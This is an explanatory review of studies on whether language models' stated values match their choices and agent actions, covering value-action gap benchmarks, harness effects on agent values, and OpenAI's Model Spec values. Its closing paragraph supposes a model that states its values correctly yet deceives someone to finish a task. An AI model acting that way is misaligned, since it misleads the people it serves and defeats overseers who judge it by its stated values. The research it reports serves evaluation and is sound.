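A developer might check a trained or prompted model by giving it a values questionnaire, but this works only if the model's answers match its choices. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether they match in 132 scenarios, each combining a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. For each of 56 values, a model first said how much it agreed with the value in that setting. Separately, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. For example, one action expressing social power was deciding which health care provider the family visits and making sure everyone complies.

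The researchers measured agreement between statements and choices with an F1 score, which is 1 when they match perfectly. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

GPT-4o-mini's stated values and chosen actions conflicted in only 15.5 percent of cases, despite an F1 score of 0.564. The score is low because it appears to measure only how well the model's stated rejections match its choices, and the model rejected few values. The two figures imply that when the model said it disagreed with a value, it chose the action rejecting that value only about half the time. Its endorsements predicted its choices much more reliably. The gap therefore matters most where a developer wants a model not to act on a value, such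 as power.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic decisions and tested people alongside models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that express different values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions and a 40-item version of the PVQ, though each American saw just over 100 of the scenarios. The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often respondents chose actions expressing it was .32 for models and .41 for people. Such a gap between values and choices is well known in people.

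These correlations appear to compare average profiles across ten values. With so few points, a correlation of .32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.4 to .8, so there is no good evidence that models are less consistent than people.

The scenarios may partly measure which actions make good advice, rather than what people or models value. On average, people and models chose the values at almost the same rates, with a correlation of .99. If the most sensible option for someone in debt expresses security, nearly everyone will choose it, whatever they value. Choices like this would match the questionnaire poorly even for someone who always acts on their values.

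When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models which action best reflected it, the models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. Accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percentage points when the models had to answer as a person who holds that value. Failure to understand the values therefore can't explain most of the mismatch between the models' questionnaire answers and their choices.

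The models also made almost identical choices, with correlations of .99 or higher for every pair, whether an American or a Chinese company had built them. People's profiles differed widely, and some were nearly the reverse of others. An assistant with no information about its users would therefore give Ana and Ben much the same advice, close to what the average person would choose. This supports the case for personalizing advice with information from either a survey or past choices.

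### Values in agents

Many models now work as agents that take a series of actions, such as searching records, sending messages and changing files. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated work environments. Each task contains a conflict between two values that the instructions do not mention, so the agent's priorities show only in what it does. Another model scores the whole sequence of actions for how far it served each value. The values come from 28 psychological systems of values, including Schwartz's.

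When Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the models' priorities differed markedly between the two. A comparison across studies also suggests a difference, though the models and tasks vary. On the questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used, models ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top. In agent tasks based on the same questionnaire, 14 newer models scored highest on security (6.9 on a ten-point scale), self-direction (6.8) and universalism (6.5), while benevolence was near the bottom at 5.2. A developer who had relied on the questionnaire would have expected more benevolent agents.

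An agent's values also depend on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The researchers ran three models in four harnesses. A model's score on a given value varied by more than one point between harnesses in 74 percent of cases, and by more than two in 26 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh among Schwartz's values in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. The effects were hard to predict, because the same harness could raise the score for a value in one model and lower it in another.

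Dong and colleagues compare these changes with differences of 0.3 to 1.25 points between models. The comparison makes the harness look more important than the model because it uses each model's average over several values, and averages vary less than single scores. On purity, a value from moral foundations theory, Grok 4.20 scored 3.3 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.4. Since both the model and the harness affect scores, developers need to test them together.

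The researchers also tried to impose a new order on the five moral foundations. A prompt put 1.3 of the five in the right place on average, compared with one for a random order. Skills, which are packages of instructions that the harness loads, put 3.7 in the right place. The comparison favors skills because the researchers counted only the best of three harnesses for each model. Even so, GPT-5.4 reproduced the full target order in one harness, which shows that a stated ranking of values can govern an agent's conduct under the right conditions.

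### Values written down in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies also set out values for their models in prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This resembles the main argument for construct-level targets, that values can guide a system in situations nobody foresaw.

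OpenAI chose the five values rather than deriving them from a survey, so unlike a user's profile they cannot misdescribe anyone, though people can disagree with the choice. They also describe a role rather than a person. Care is close to Schwartz's benevolence, but faithfulness to human intent has no counterpart in his circle of values, because it concerns how an assistant should relate to the people it works for. Human agency differs from self-direction, the wish to decide for oneself, because it is about protecting other people's freedom to decide. This focus on a role makes the document closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to align AI systems with the norms of their role.

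The two kinds of target also handle conflicts between values differently. An assistant using Ana's scores can weigh security against benevolence by multiplying and comparing numbers, so enough of one value can always outweigh another. The Model Spec makes faithfulness the foundation and sets boundaries that the other values cannot override. It also explains what the values require, and treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what the user wants. A score of +0.5 for security includes no such explanation, so people and models can draw opposite conclusions from it.

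Written values aren't meant to predict what people will do, so the weak link between survey answers and human behavior doesn't affect them. But a model's actions can still differ from the values it states. It could explain all five values correctly and still deceive someone to finish a task. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Testing whether this works requires watching models do real tasks in which, for example, honesty conflicts with what the user asked for.
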